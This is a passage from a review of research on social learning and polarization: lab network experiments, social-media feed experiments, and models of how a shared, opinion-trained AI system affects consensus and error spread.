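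The original paper also recommended copying a little too often. *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) showed that copying a contact is always best only if that contact is also better informed than all of the player's other contacts. The correction changes the advice for one position in one of the three networks and doesn't affect the empirical results.

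### What people do with a map of the network

In *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, Grimm and Mengel (2020) varied how much players knew about the network and found that this affected how many guesses were right. A player who follows the majority counts only the guesses she sees and doesn't use information about the network, so their players must have been doing more than counting.

The naive rule matched more individual decisions than the Bayesian one, but each rule correctly predicted only about 25 to 30 percent of the beliefs on which groups agreed. A rule can fit most individual decisions and still wrongly predict what the group ends up believing, because a few unexpected early decisions can change what everyone sees later.

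Grimm and Mengel found that people partly discount information from contacts who influence one another, though more crudely than a Bayesian would. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, describe the adjusted rule that Grimm and Mengel propose. A player gives more weight to her own signal if many of her contacts are linked to each other, and divides the remaining weight equally among her contacts. Relying more on their own signals gives people in close-knit groups some protection against redundancy neglect.

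People also seem to reason more naively when the problem is harder. In networks of three, Choi, Gale and Kariv found that a Bayesian model fits well if it allows for mistakes. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker found that many players reasoned well when everyone saw all earlier choices, but that the naive model did better than the rational one on a more complicated network. Few players on that network showed the anti-imitation that correct reasoning required. Real social networks are far more complicated than either, which makes it more plausible that people use simple rules outside the laboratory.

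### Eight communities of five

*Learning in Networks* (Choi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether a segregated network sustains disagreement. The experiment compared three networks of 40 people in which each person observed about four others. In the first, the links were random. The second, a block network meant to reflect homophily, had eight communities of five. A link within a community was 60 times as likely as one between communities, so about 87 percent of a person's links should be within their own community. The third, called the Royal Family, was a ring in which everyone also observed the same three people.

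On each network, four groups played six games of 12 rounds. Signals were right 70 percent of the time. The researchers used the same 24 sets of signals on all three networks, so differences between networks don't come from differences in the signals.

The supplement to *Learning in Networks* measures how far each group moved from its first split towards unanimity. It also compares the communities' average guesses in the second half of each game, and counts the gap between the highest and lowest averages as wide if it is more than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the other two networks, "communities" are just sets of five players with the same position numbers as in the block network.

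| | Random | Block | Royal Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards unanimity by round 12 | 44% | 30% | 63% |
| Games with a wide gap between communities | 50% | 75% | 46% |

In the block network, 52 percent of communities were unanimous, compared with 38 percent in the random network, and communities differed more from one another. Half of the games on the random network also had a wide gap between at least two sets of five players, so segregation accounted for only part of the disagreement, adding six such games out of 24. Players in the Royal Family network agreed more, but more often on the wrong answer, because everyone saw the same three people.

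The majority rule predicted 88 percent of guesses. It would also have matched about 60 percent of random guesses and 75 percent of the guesses of people who only repeated their own signal, so the 88 percent is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems. Cases where the rules disagree are more informative. Players followed their own signal 25 to 29 percent of the time when the majority rule contradicted it. Only about 10 percent of players followed the contact a Bayesian would copy when the majority rule contradicted that contact's guess.

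Carelessness probably caused some of the remaining disagreement. About 10 percent of guesses in the first two rounds contradicted both the Bayesian rule and the majority rule. Choi and colleagues simulated people who followed the majority but guessed at random 10 to 15 percent of the time, and the simulations produced about as much consensus as the experiment.

### Clinging to one's own evidence

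Agranov and colleagues used networks of 18 people and let each game run until nobody had changed their guess for three rounds in a row. Two of their seven networks consisted of two groups of nine. Everyone in a group could see everyone else in it, and only one or three links connected the two groups.

Suppose seven people in the first group and four in the second have signals for white. White then has 11 of the 18 signals, but under the majority rule the second group settles on blue and stays there. Bayesians would almost always find the overall majority. If the people who link the groups disagree, they can infer how strong the other side's evidence is by noticing that someone there has not yet changed her guess. Agranov and colleagues consider this inference possible in theory but far too demanding for most people.

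When at least 14 of the 18 signals were right, actual players did about as well on these networks as on the one where everybody saw everybody. With at most four wrong signals, neither group of nine could have a wrong majority, so the groups didn't need to learn from each other. When only 10 or 11 signals were right, and communication between the groups mattered more, they often failed.

People did not fully combine their evidence, even on the network where everyone saw everyone else's guesses. In the second round, a player who had seen all the first guesses only needed to follow the majority. Many whose own signal was in the minority kept their first guess instead, though less often when the majority was large. This under-reaction appeared on every network. When everyone saw everyone, the majority of players still ended up with the right answer in all but one of 38 games, but some players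 did not join them.

Players also copied better-informed contacts too rarely. In one network, a gatekeeper saw all 17 other players. Eight formed a close-knit group with her, and the other nine were linked only to her. From the third round on, everyone else should have copied her. In a follow-up, the researchers gave the gatekeeper no signal and told everyone so. This removed over 70 percent of the mistakes that gatekeepers had made when their own signal was in the minority, and the others copied her more often. People evidently expect anyone who has their own evidence to stick to it, and hesitate to copy them.

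This is consistent with the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, in which people keep returning to their first opinions. It could also be explained by ordinary averaging in which a player gives extra weight to her last guess, which would make her slow to change but only delay agreement. The two explanations predict the same behaviour for anyone who has never changed her guess, because her first and last guesses are the same. The gatekeeper experiment suggests that people are attached to their evidence rather than to their last guess. Players who have already switched would provide a better test, since only those following the Friedkin–Johnsen rule should be drawn back to their first guess.

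Agranov and colleagues found that neither the Bayesian nor the naive model fits their data, even when the models allow for noise, extra weight on one's own guess or a mixture of Bayesian and naive participants. They suggest that people may be reluctant to change their minds, but less so as the evidence for change grows.

Imitation can help even if it brings no new evidence. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues compared people who saw only a public data set with people who also saw what others had done. The second group made the best choice more often, so people who process evidence badly may gain from copying someone who processed it better.

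### When seeing more people makes things worse

Players in these games guess repeatedly, whereas the theory of naive herding concerns people who choose once, in order. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* tested the theory's prediction that later people are less accurate when they see more of the earlier choices. Dasaratha and He recruited 1,040 people online and placed them in 260 sequences of 40, with each person taking part in ten. People had a 25 percent chance of seeing each earlier person's choice in half of the sequences, and a 75 percent chance in the other half. Each person also had a private signal that was right 69 percent of the time.

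The researchers had announced in advance that they would look at the last eight people in each sequence.

| Share of the last eight people who were right | Sparse (25%) | Dense (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for naive people | 88% | 78% |
| Main experiment | 78% | 73% |
| Follow-up with independent predecessors | 68% | 73% |

Compared with using only their own signals, people gained 8.7 percentage points in accuracy on sparse networks and 4.1 on dense ones (p = 0.024). Perfect reasoners would have been right at least 97 percent of the time on the dense networks, so they could have gained little from sparser ones.

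The follow-up, with 624 people, tested whether repetition had made the denser network do worse in the first experiment. The first 32 people in each sequence saw nobody else's guesses, so their own were independent, and the last eight in each treatment saw only guesses from those 32. This time the denser network gave better results (p = 0.039). Seeing many people's guesses therefore does harm only if those people have been copying. This is strong evidence for redundancy neglect, because a general dislike of too much information would have made the denser network worse in both experiments.

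People also made too little use of what they saw. In the main experiment, they went against their own signal only 37 percent as often as the naive model predicts. In the dense version of the follow-up, a player saw about 24 independent guesses. Although the first 32 people often misused their signals, a player who followed the majority of those 24 guesses would have been right nearly 90 percent of the time. Players were right 73 percent of the time.

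Redundancy neglect and reliance on one's own signal partly offset each other. Someone who follows her own signal instead of the crowd gives later players useful new evidence and interrupts her group's run of identical choices. This makes it seem unlikely that partly segregated groups would split permanently with nobody ever choosing against their own side, as Dasaratha and He derived, although most members of each group might still herd. The experiment doesn't test this, because it varied how many people each player saw and did not divide players into groups.

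### Slow agreement or none

The experiments show that segregated networks can keep people apart until the game ends. It is harder to tell what would have happened afterwards.

Even if the players in the block network had averaged opinions on a fine scale, twelve rounds would have been too few to close the gaps between communities, which would still have been about a quarter of their original size at the end. However, the players in Choi and colleagues' experiment had nearly stopped changing their guesses by then. About 20 percent switched in the second round of a game and about 10 percent in the last round, falling to roughly 5 percent in the last round of later games. Agranov and colleagues also waited for guesses to stop changing.

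A guess can stay the same while the opinion behind it changes. A player whose confidence in blue falls from 90 to 55 percent over ten rounds says "blue" every time, so three rounds without a change of guess don't show that everyone has stopped learning. An experiment by Corazzini and colleagues allowed finer messages. Groups of four had to estimate the average of their signals and could pass on actual numbers. Their estimates showed the double counting that naive averaging predicts, but four people are too few to form two segregated groups of any size.

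The questions are also neutral, since nobody has a stake in the colour of a ball or a reason to distrust people who saw a different one. These games can show how people combine evidence, but they leave out the distrust and hostility that other models rely on.

### A design that could tell them apart

A better experiment would use two equal-sized groups, with 90 percent of each person's contacts in her own group. One group would start with mostly yellow signals and the other with mostly blue ones, and everyone would report a probability instead of a guess. The explanations then predict different paths for the gap between the groups' average reports. The table assumes an anchoring weight of 0.1 for people who hold on to their first opinions.

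| Share of the first gap that remains | Plain averaging | Anchored averaging |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 rounds | 33% | 48% |
| After 10 rounds | 11% | 38% |
| After 20 rounds | 1% | 36% |

After five rounds, ordinary noise could hide the difference, but after 20 it would be easy to see. Players should therefore play a fixed, large number of rounds, even if their reports seem to have settled. If they report whole percentages, rounding alone could preserve a gap of up to five points, so the gap may not close completely.

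Other groups would play the same game with yes-or-no guesses. If the gap lasts only in those groups, coarse communication is sustaining it. If it lasts in both kinds of group, anchoring is a better explanation. A third set of groups, in which everyone sees everyone else, would show how much disagreement carelessness and under-reaction cause without segregation.

After round 20, the experimenter could redraw the network so that people have half their contacts in each group. Plain averagers would then lose any remaining gap almost at once, while people with an anchoring weight of 0.1 would keep a tenth of the original gap. To separate anchoring from slow updating, the experimenter could also compare players who agree now but started with different signals, as in the survey test of the Friedkin–Johnsen rule.

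These experiments need many separate groups because people in the same network influence one another. As Chandrasekhar and Jackson explain, this leaves researchers with fewer independent observations than players. The 11,520 guesses that Choi and colleagues collected on their block network came from only four groups of people.

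## Evidence from partisan groups and social media

Unlike the players in laboratory games, people who argue about immigration or climate change have a stake in the answer, and they often know which side a speaker is on. Partisans hear mostly from their own side and disagree with the other, but the segregation may not be what causes the disagreement.

Suppose a survey finds that 80 percent of people's friends share their view of a policy. People may have chosen friends who already agreed with them, come to agree with friends they made for other reasons, or formed the same views as their friends because they live in the same town and follow the same news. The survey result fits all three explanations. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, call it "notoriously difficult" to tell whether networks shape opinions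 or the reverse. Surveying the same people repeatedly helps only partly, since someone may join a group because her views are already moving towards it. In a randomized experiment, chance decides whose contacts change, so any systematic difference in opinion afterwards must come from the change.

### How segregated people's feeds are

The most complete measurements come from Facebook. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, analysed what American adults saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020. Facebook's software scored each user's politics from 0 (left) to 1 (right). The researchers counted friends, pages and groups as liberal if they scored 0.4 or below and as conservative if they scored 0.6 or above. The median user got 50.4 percent of content from like-minded sources and 14.7 percent from cross-cutting sources, which lean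 the other way. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

In the two-group averaging model, these shares give a homophily h of about 0.36. Leaving out sources in the middle, which influence both sides equally, raises h to 0.55. At these values, averaging would shrink a gap between the parties to 1 percent of its size in five to eight rounds. Explaining the Iraq polls by delay alone required an h of about 0.993, so the segregation measured on Facebook is far too weak to do so.

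However, users may not be equally influenced by every post they see. If they gave each cross-cutting post a tenth as much weight as a like-minded one, and ignored posts that were neither, h would be 0.94 and the gap would take 79 rounds to close.

On X, formerly Twitter, Democrats saw more one-sided feeds than Republicans and Independents did. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that conservative posts made up 9.3 percent of the political content the algorithm showed to Democrats and 54.2 percent of what it showed to Republicans and Independents. With unequal groups, h is the sum of the two own-side shares minus 1, or about 0.45 here. One group with a fairly mixed feed is enough to keep h low. A chronological feed of the accounts Democrats followed contained even less conservative content, 5.4 percent, so the algorithm did not create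 their isolation.

Researchers disagree about what such figures mean. Nyhan and colleagues consider theirs inconsistent with the worst fears about echo chambers, yet fewer than a third of Facebook users got a quarter or more of their content from sources on the other political side. The figures also describe the politics of the source rather than the message, so a liberal friend's holiday photographs count as liberal content. Only about 7 percent of what the median user saw was about politics, and a similar share was news. Offline contact is harder to measure because nobody logs conversations at home or at work the way Facebook logs its feeds. Nyhan and colleagues note that the Facebook pattern resembles the homophily of real-world networks, and that social media supply only a small part of most people's information.

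### Like-minded groups that became more accurate

Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola put people into groups of only Democrats or only Republicans and asked them politically charged factual questions, such as how much unemployment had changed under Barack Obama. Participants could revise their answers after seeing those of others in their group. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019), individual answers became 35 percent more accurate. The two parties' answers also moved closer together, although Democrats and Republicans had no contact with each other.

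Plain averaging can produce both results. Suppose the right answer is 7, three Democrats say 2, 6 and 10, and three Republicans say 4, 8 and 12. If everyone adopts their own group's average, the Democrats all say 6 and the Republicans all say 8. The average error falls from 3 to 1, and the average distance between a Democrat and a Republican falls from 4.2 to 2. But the gap between the party averages is still 2. That gap closes only if people nearer the truth have more influence in their groups, for instance because they revise their answers less.

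The experiment counts against the idea that talk among like-minded people always makes them more extreme. It fits the theoretical result that homophily alone cannot create a gap between groups. It is a weaker test of herding because participants saw numerical estimates rather than yes-or-no choices.

Becker also warns that the participants were motivated to be accurate. *Do you really believe that?* reports that when researchers asked people for their attitudes, about 15 percent of Republicans vehemently denied that temperatures had risen over the past century, and about 30 percent of Democrats strongly rejected any link between an area's racial make-up and its crime rate. When the researchers paid people for accurate estimates, these extreme groups disappeared and the two parties' typical answers hardly differed. Some disagreement in surveys may therefore express loyalty more than belief,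 and an experiment that rewards accuracy could remove the disagreement it is meant to study.

### What a segregated network lets through

Segregation can also change which messages reach people. In *Network segregation and the propagation of misinformation*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2023) built 16 online networks, each with 96 liberals and conservatives who had six neighbours. In eight networks the two sides were fully mixed, and in the other eight they were as separate as possible. Participants didn't know their neighbours' politics. The researchers released 32 messages into every network and asked people to share only what they believed. Half the messages were false, and half favoured each side.

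In their model, a person shares a message with probability p + b if it favours her side and p − b if it doesn't, where p is higher for more plausible messages and b is her bias. Suppose an implausible message has p = 0.2, b is 0.15, and each person who shares the message reaches four people who haven't seen it. In a mixed network, half of those four are on the side it favours, so the biases cancel, an average of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 people pass it on, and it dies out. In a segregated group that it favours, an average of 4 × 0.35 = 1.4 people pass it on, and it spreads. A more plausible message, with p = 0.7, spreads in both networks.

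The experiment supported this. People who received a false message that suited their side were about equally likely to share it in segregated and mixed networks (36.5 and 35.8 percent). But such messages reached 70.6 percent of the people they suited in segregated networks and 35.5 percent in mixed ones. Multiplying the sharing rate by the reach gives the share of those people who passed on a typical false message, about 26 percent in segregated networks and 13 percent in mixed ones. False messages also made up a larger share of everything people passed on in segregated networks, by 7.2 percentage points (p = 0.012).

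Golub and Jackson found that homophily barely affects the spread of news, but they assumed that people pass on whatever they hear. Homophily matters a great deal if people pass on mainly what suits their side, because segregation can then supply each group with different news. In the averaging model, a steady difference in news keeps the groups' opinions apart permanently. However, Stein and colleagues measured sharing rather than attitudes, and they compared two extremes, while real networks lie somewhere in between.

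### Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook

The most direct field test of segregation took place on Facebook around the 2020 presidential election. For three months, Nyhan and colleagues moved all content from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a random half of their participants. The final sample had 23,377 users.

| Source of content | Control group | Treated group |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
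| Cross-cutting | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The treatment had no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including how extreme users' views were, their beliefs about election misconduct and their affective polarization (how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other). The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero.

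Averaging predicts only a small effect if Facebook is a minor influence on opinion. If the average Republican is at 1, the average Democrat at −1 and neutral sources at 0, a Republican's feed averages 0.33 in the control group and 0.08 in the treated group. On an issue where the party averages are 1.5 standard deviations apart, that difference is about 0.19 standard deviations. A user who gives Facebook a tenth of the weight in forming her opinion would then move by about 0.02 standard deviations, which the experiment could not have distinguished from zero on most outcomes. But its results make it unlikely that Facebook had most of the influence on people's political opinions, at least if they respond to a new feed within three months.

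Treated users also partly counteracted the change. They were more likely than the control group to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, and less likely to react to cross-cutting ones. This supports the view that whom people listen to depends on their own choices as well as their network.

### Hearing from the other side

In late 2017, Bail and colleagues offered a random group of Twitter users 11 dollars to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposing political side.

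Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale of policy opinions (p = 0.008). The estimate rises to 0.60 points for those who could answer every weekly question about the messages, but there were only 53 of them. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance.

In averaging models, people move towards the opinions they hear, so the Republican result favours models in which people reject the other side's views. Group identity was central to this study, whereas the laboratory experiment cited by Eger left it out. But the result is weak support for a general rule of rejection, because it appeared in only one party. The reposted accounts also belonged to elites, who are more polarized than ordinary voters, and Republicans may have reacted to seeing more political content of any kind. Bail and colleagues also note that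 two later studies failed to replicate earlier findings that factual corrections, including corrections about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, can backfire.

In a field experiment published in 2021, Levy found the opposite effect after asking people to subscribe to news outlets that leaned against their views. This reduced affective polarization by 0.96 points on a 100-point scale, or about 0.03 standard deviations, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The two experiments don't strictly conflict, because Levy's figure concerns feelings about the parties and Bail's concerns policy opinions. But they suggest that the effect of contact depends on who is speaking and how.

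Distrust can also spread to questions that have nothing to do with politics. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) found that people thought politically like-minded others were better at an unrelated task, and turned to them even when others were more accurate. Weatherall and O'Connor's model assumes a similar habit. If this habit is common, measurements of political contact understate how segregated people's influence on each other is.

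### Less hostility in the feed

Newer experiments change the tone or content of the posts people see and largely leave the mix of sources to the platform. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. For a week in summer 2024, a browser extension moved these posts down in some people's X feeds and added more of them to others'.

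The 1,256 participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with control groups, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer afterwards, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are only just statistically significant. The models of out-group hostility fix people's feelings about a group in advance, whereas in this experiment those feelings responded to what people read.

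Stray and colleagues tested five ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 participants. Two methods moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion or careful reasoning, and one of these also moved down posts containing insults or outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the parties, the fourth favoured posts likely to interest people in both parties, and the fifth added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

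Taken together, the methods reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The difference between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own. The largest reductions came from adding news (0.044 standard deviations) and from combining constructive posts with less outrage (0.042). The other three methods had effects in the same direction, but none was statistically significant. Empathy for the other party and support for partisan violence did not measurably change, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

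The experiments give some support to the view that hostility keeps people apart, but they don't establish that segregation is unimportant or that tone matters more than who is speaking. Experiments on tone found effects and the Facebook experiment on sources found none, but an effect of 0.027 lies well inside the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out. The experiments also differ in year, platform and participants.

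### Can a few months undo years of sorting?

People who have spent years among like-minded others may need more than three months of a different feed for their views to change. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture the effects of earlier Facebook use.

Plain averaging gives this objection little support, because each new opinion depends only on current opinions and current contacts. If a person's contacts change, her opinion should begin to move in the next round, however long she spent in a segregated network. Past segregation can slow or stop that movement only if it has left something that resists change, such as an attachment to her first opinion, distrust of the other side, or the contacts she made during that time.

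In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the platform's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for about seven weeks. Moving users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The opposite switch had no detectable effect on those opinions. Neither switch changed affective polarization.

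The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them. Even in chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had tried the algorithm than for people who had not. The algorithm had changed the network in a way that would last after it was switched off. The comparison is imperfect because people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. But it shows why switching something off is a poor test of whether it ever had an effect. Earlier experiments that replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram also found no effect, whereas a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook altogether reduced political polarization.

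Rankings can also sort audiences. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalized rankings that also rewarded engagement made audiences more polarized and increased the consumption of extreme content.

Some evidence counts against the objection. If years of exposure on Facebook had hardened people's views, newer users should have responded more to the change in their feeds, but Nyhan and colleagues found no difference by age or by years since joining. This finding is weak evidence about the effects of decades of sorting offline, which newer users have also been through.

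### Do small effects mean that segregation matters little?

These experiments change the feeds of scattered individuals but not those of their friends. If everyone's contacts changed, each person would also hear from friends who had become more moderate.

The Friedkin–Johnsen rule illustrates the difference between changing one person's contacts and changing everyone's. Suppose 95 percent of each person's contacts are in their own group and everyone has an anchoring weight of 0.1. The gap between the groups then settles at 53 percent of its original size. Lowering the share of like-minded contacts to 90 percent for one person moves her opinion 9 percent closer to the midpoint, while lowering it to 90 percent for everyone shrinks the gap by 32 percent.

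However, this multiplier is large only when segregation is strong. With the exposure shares from the Facebook experiment, the same calculation gives 22 percent for one person and 24 percent for everyone. Individual experiments can therefore greatly understate the effect of segregation only if people's real attention is much more segregated than their feeds, whether because of offline contact or because they discount the other side.

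Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for all users, partly because politicians and journalists would adapt what they post. They also could not alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Still, the ranking methods reduced affective polarization by only 1.5 degrees, compared with a rise in the United States of about 24 degrees over four decades, or 0.6 degrees a year.

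Reducing exposure may also have a smaller effect than increasing it. Nyhan and colleagues raise this possibility for like-minded content, which they chose not to increase for ethical reasons. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, a 91 percent cut in exposure to hostile posts warmed feelings about as much as a 23 percent increase cooled them, so the increase had more than four times the effect per percentage point. Both estimates are imprecise. The two changes were also not exact opposites, because the added posts all came from the reader's own side of politics.

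## What happens when every group consults the same AI system

Partisans who see different posts on Facebook or X can ask the same chatbot the same question. If it answers everyone alike, its answer resembles a public signal, and one reliable public signal can end a cascade among perfect reasoners. But a public signal such as a published trial adds evidence from outside the groups' discussions, whereas developers train chatbots partly on what people write, some of which now comes from chatbots. A shared chatbot could therefore bring groups into agreement without making them better informed.

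### An AI as one more member of the network

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI to the averaging model. If a(t) is its output in round t, each person's next opinion is

pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ Tᵢⱼpⱼ(t) + βᵢa(t).

The reliance βᵢ is the weight that person i gives to the AI, and the rest of her attention goes to other people as before. The AI's output changes too:

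a(t+1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ) Σᵢ αᵢpᵢ(t).

The training weights αᵢ add up to 1 and measure how much each person's opinion counts in the training data. A group may count for more because its members write more online, or because the developer gives their writing extra weight. The number ρ sets the speed of updating. If ρ is close to 1, the output barely changes between rounds, and if it is close to 0, the output follows current opinion. The AI's first output, before anyone has talked, is a weighted average of people's private signals.

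Everyone starts with one equally good signal and no new evidence arrives later, so the best possible estimate is the simple average of all the signals. Acemoglu and colleagues call the distance between this average and the final consensus the learning gap. A gap of zero means people have made full use of their evidence, though the evidence may still be misleading.

### Why the groups always agree

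Everyone listens to the AI at least a little, and its output depends on people's opinions. The network that includes the AI therefore meets the conditions of the ordinary consensus theorem, so lasting disagreement is impossible in this model.

The AI also speeds up agreement. Both groups hear the same output, so it cancels out of the gap between their opinions. For two equal groups with islands homophily h and the same reliance β on the AI, each round multiplies the gap by (1 − β)h. With 99 percent of contacts inside the group and a reliance of 0.1, the gap falls to 1 percent of its initial size in 37 rounds, compared with 228 without the AI. Even two groups with no direct contact would reach that point in 44 rounds.

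This result depends on plain averaging. If people also hold on to their first opinions with an anchoring weight of 0.1, the same AI only reduces the lasting gap from 85 to 48 percent of the initial gap.

### Whose information counts

Agreement is certain in the model, so the important question is how much each group's evidence contributes to it. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, its signals should have two thirds of the influence. In a segregated network they have more, because members of the larger group have more people like themselves to link to, and influence grows with the number of contacts. As segregation becomes complete, the majority's share approaches 80 percent.

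If both groups rely on the AI equally, the formula that Acemoglu and colleagues derive for the consensus simplifies. Let s be the majority's share of influence from talk alone and α its share of the training weight. With the AI, its share of influence is

(1 − k)s + kα, where k = β/(β + 1 − ρ) × (1 + (1 − ρ)h/(1 − (1 − β)h)).

The factor k lies between 0 and 1 and rises with spectral homophily, h. In a well-mixed society, opinions travel mostly from person to person, so the training weights have limited effect. In a very segregated one, the AI carries most of the information between groups, and k approaches 1. The training weights then almost entirely determine whose evidence counts.

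The table shows the majority's share of influence for a reliance of 0.2 and ρ of 0.5. The fair share is 67 percent.

| Contacts inside own group (majority, minority) | 75%, 43% | 91%, 71% | 99%, 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| AI with 90% of training weight on the majority | 76% | 82% | 88% |
| AI with 67% on the majority | 69% | 72% | 69% |
| AI with 40% on the majority | 60% | 59% | 46% |

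Training that favours the majority adds to the advantage the majority already has. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the majority's training weight is above π²/(π² + 1), where π is the majority's size divided by the minority's, the AI always makes learning worse, and the damage grows with homophily. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, the threshold is 80 percent, which is also the most influence the majority could get from segregation alone.

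Training that favours the minority can help, but only at intermediate levels of segregation. In the left-hand column of the table, it overcorrects a small error. In the middle column, it offsets the majority's advantage and leaves a slightly smaller error than talk alone (7 points instead of 9). In the right-hand column, the AI has so much effect that the minority, a third of the population, ends up with more than half the influence.

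Real training weights are hard to observe. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined six chatbots before Sweden's 2026 election and found that their texts tended towards the positions of the largest party, the Social Democrats. Only xAI's Grok was tied between that party and the Moderates. The overall tendency would be expected if larger groups count for more in training. But the largest party's positions may also be close to the middle, and a chatbot could end up there for other reasons.

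### When the AI learns too quickly

In the table, an AI whose training weights match the sizes of the groups always improves on talk alone. The formula implies that this holds at any updating speed if both groups rely on the AI equally. The main theorem of Acemoglu and colleagues concerns a developer who knows neither how much each group relies on the AI nor how segregated society is. They ask whether a single training weight can improve learning for every pattern of reliance and every level of segregation within a given, sufficiently wide range. Practically no weight does this if the AI updates faster than a threshold speed, but a range of weights does if it updates more slowly.

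An example with the most segregated network from the table shows why. The training weights match the group sizes, and only reliance and speed vary. Without the AI, the majority has 80 percent of the influence.

| Reliance of majority and minority | Majority's influence, fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Majority's influence, slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 68% | 67% |
| 10% and 50% | 86% | 76% |
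| 50% and 10% | 45% | 59% |

A group that relies less on the AI gains influence. Its members mostly repeat one another's views, the AI absorbs those views, and the other group then takes them from the AI. With fast updating, this makes the outcome worse than talk alone in both unequal cases, and no single training weight fixes both. To improve on talk alone, the majority's training weight has to be below 55 percent if the majority relies less on the AI, and above 74 percent if the minority does. With slow updating, any weight between about 62 and 71 percent improves learning in both cases.

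A slow AI is safer because it stays near its first output, an average of what people knew before they influenced one another. Acemoglu and colleagues compare the fast case to model collapse, the decline in quality when developers train AI models on the output of other models. Slowness helps partly because their theoretical model assumes that the truth never changes and no new evidence arrives, so an AI loses nothing by keeping old information. If the question were how an epidemic was spreading, a slow AI would give out-of-date answers.

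### One general system or several specialised ones

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a global AI with local ones. This comparison involves two topics, and each group has evidence on only one. For example, doctors might know about local health and factory managers about local jobs. People without evidence on a topic start at zero, and averaging treats this zero as an informed opinion. If the signals on both topics average 1, the groups in the middle column of the earlier table end up at 0.76 on the majority's topic and 0.24 on the minority's.

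A local AI deals with one topic and learns only from the group that knows about it, but everyone can consult it. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local systems improve learning on both topics as long as each group relies on the AI for its own topic more than the other group does. If the informed group's reliance is 0.3, the other group's is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, the results rise to 0.88 and 0.56.

A global AI applies the same training weights to both topics. Giving the majority more influence therefore improves the final opinion on the majority's topic and worsens the other by the same amount, so the two final opinions always add up to 1, although the correct value for each is 1. With local systems, the two final opinions add up to more than 1, so a global AI must do worse than local systems on at least one topic.

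That argument holds only if the training weights are the same for every topic. A general chatbot that gave more weight to doctors on health and to managers on jobs would avoid the problem. The result also doesn't support having a separate chatbot for each political camp, because the local systems specialise by subject and both groups consult all of them.

### Errors that return through training

In *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, Bos and Bosi (2026) ask whether errors die out or grow when AI learns from a society that it also informs. They measure distortion, the distance between people's beliefs and the truth, and reduce the network to two numbers, the average distortion in society (e) and the distortion in the AI's output (q).

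e(t+1) = (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)A e(t) + μ(1 − κ)q(t)]

q(t+1) = γq(t) + (1 − γ)e(t)

People get a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from one another. The amplification A is above 1 if errors grow as people repeat them, for example when a platform promotes exaggerated posts. Each round, verification removes a share δ of all distortion, and a filter removes a share κ of the AI's errors before they reach anyone. In each round of retraining, the AI keeps a share γ of its old distortion and takes the rest from society.

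Errors die out if (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)A + μ(1 − κ)] is below 1. Setting it equal to 1 gives the minimum filter:

κ* = 1 − (1 − A(1 − δ)(1 − μ)) / ((1 − δ)μ).

If amplification is 1.2, verification is 0.05 and the AI share is 0.3, conversation passes on 0.95 × 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.798 of the existing distortion and unfiltered AI adds 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. The total is 1.083, so errors grow. To stop the growth, a filter must reduce the AI's contribution to 0.202, a cut of 1 − 0.202/0.285, or about 29 percent. The speed of retraining doesn't affect this figure, only how fast errors grow without a filter. They double about every 13 rounds if γ is 0.5 and about every 28 rounds if it is 0.9.

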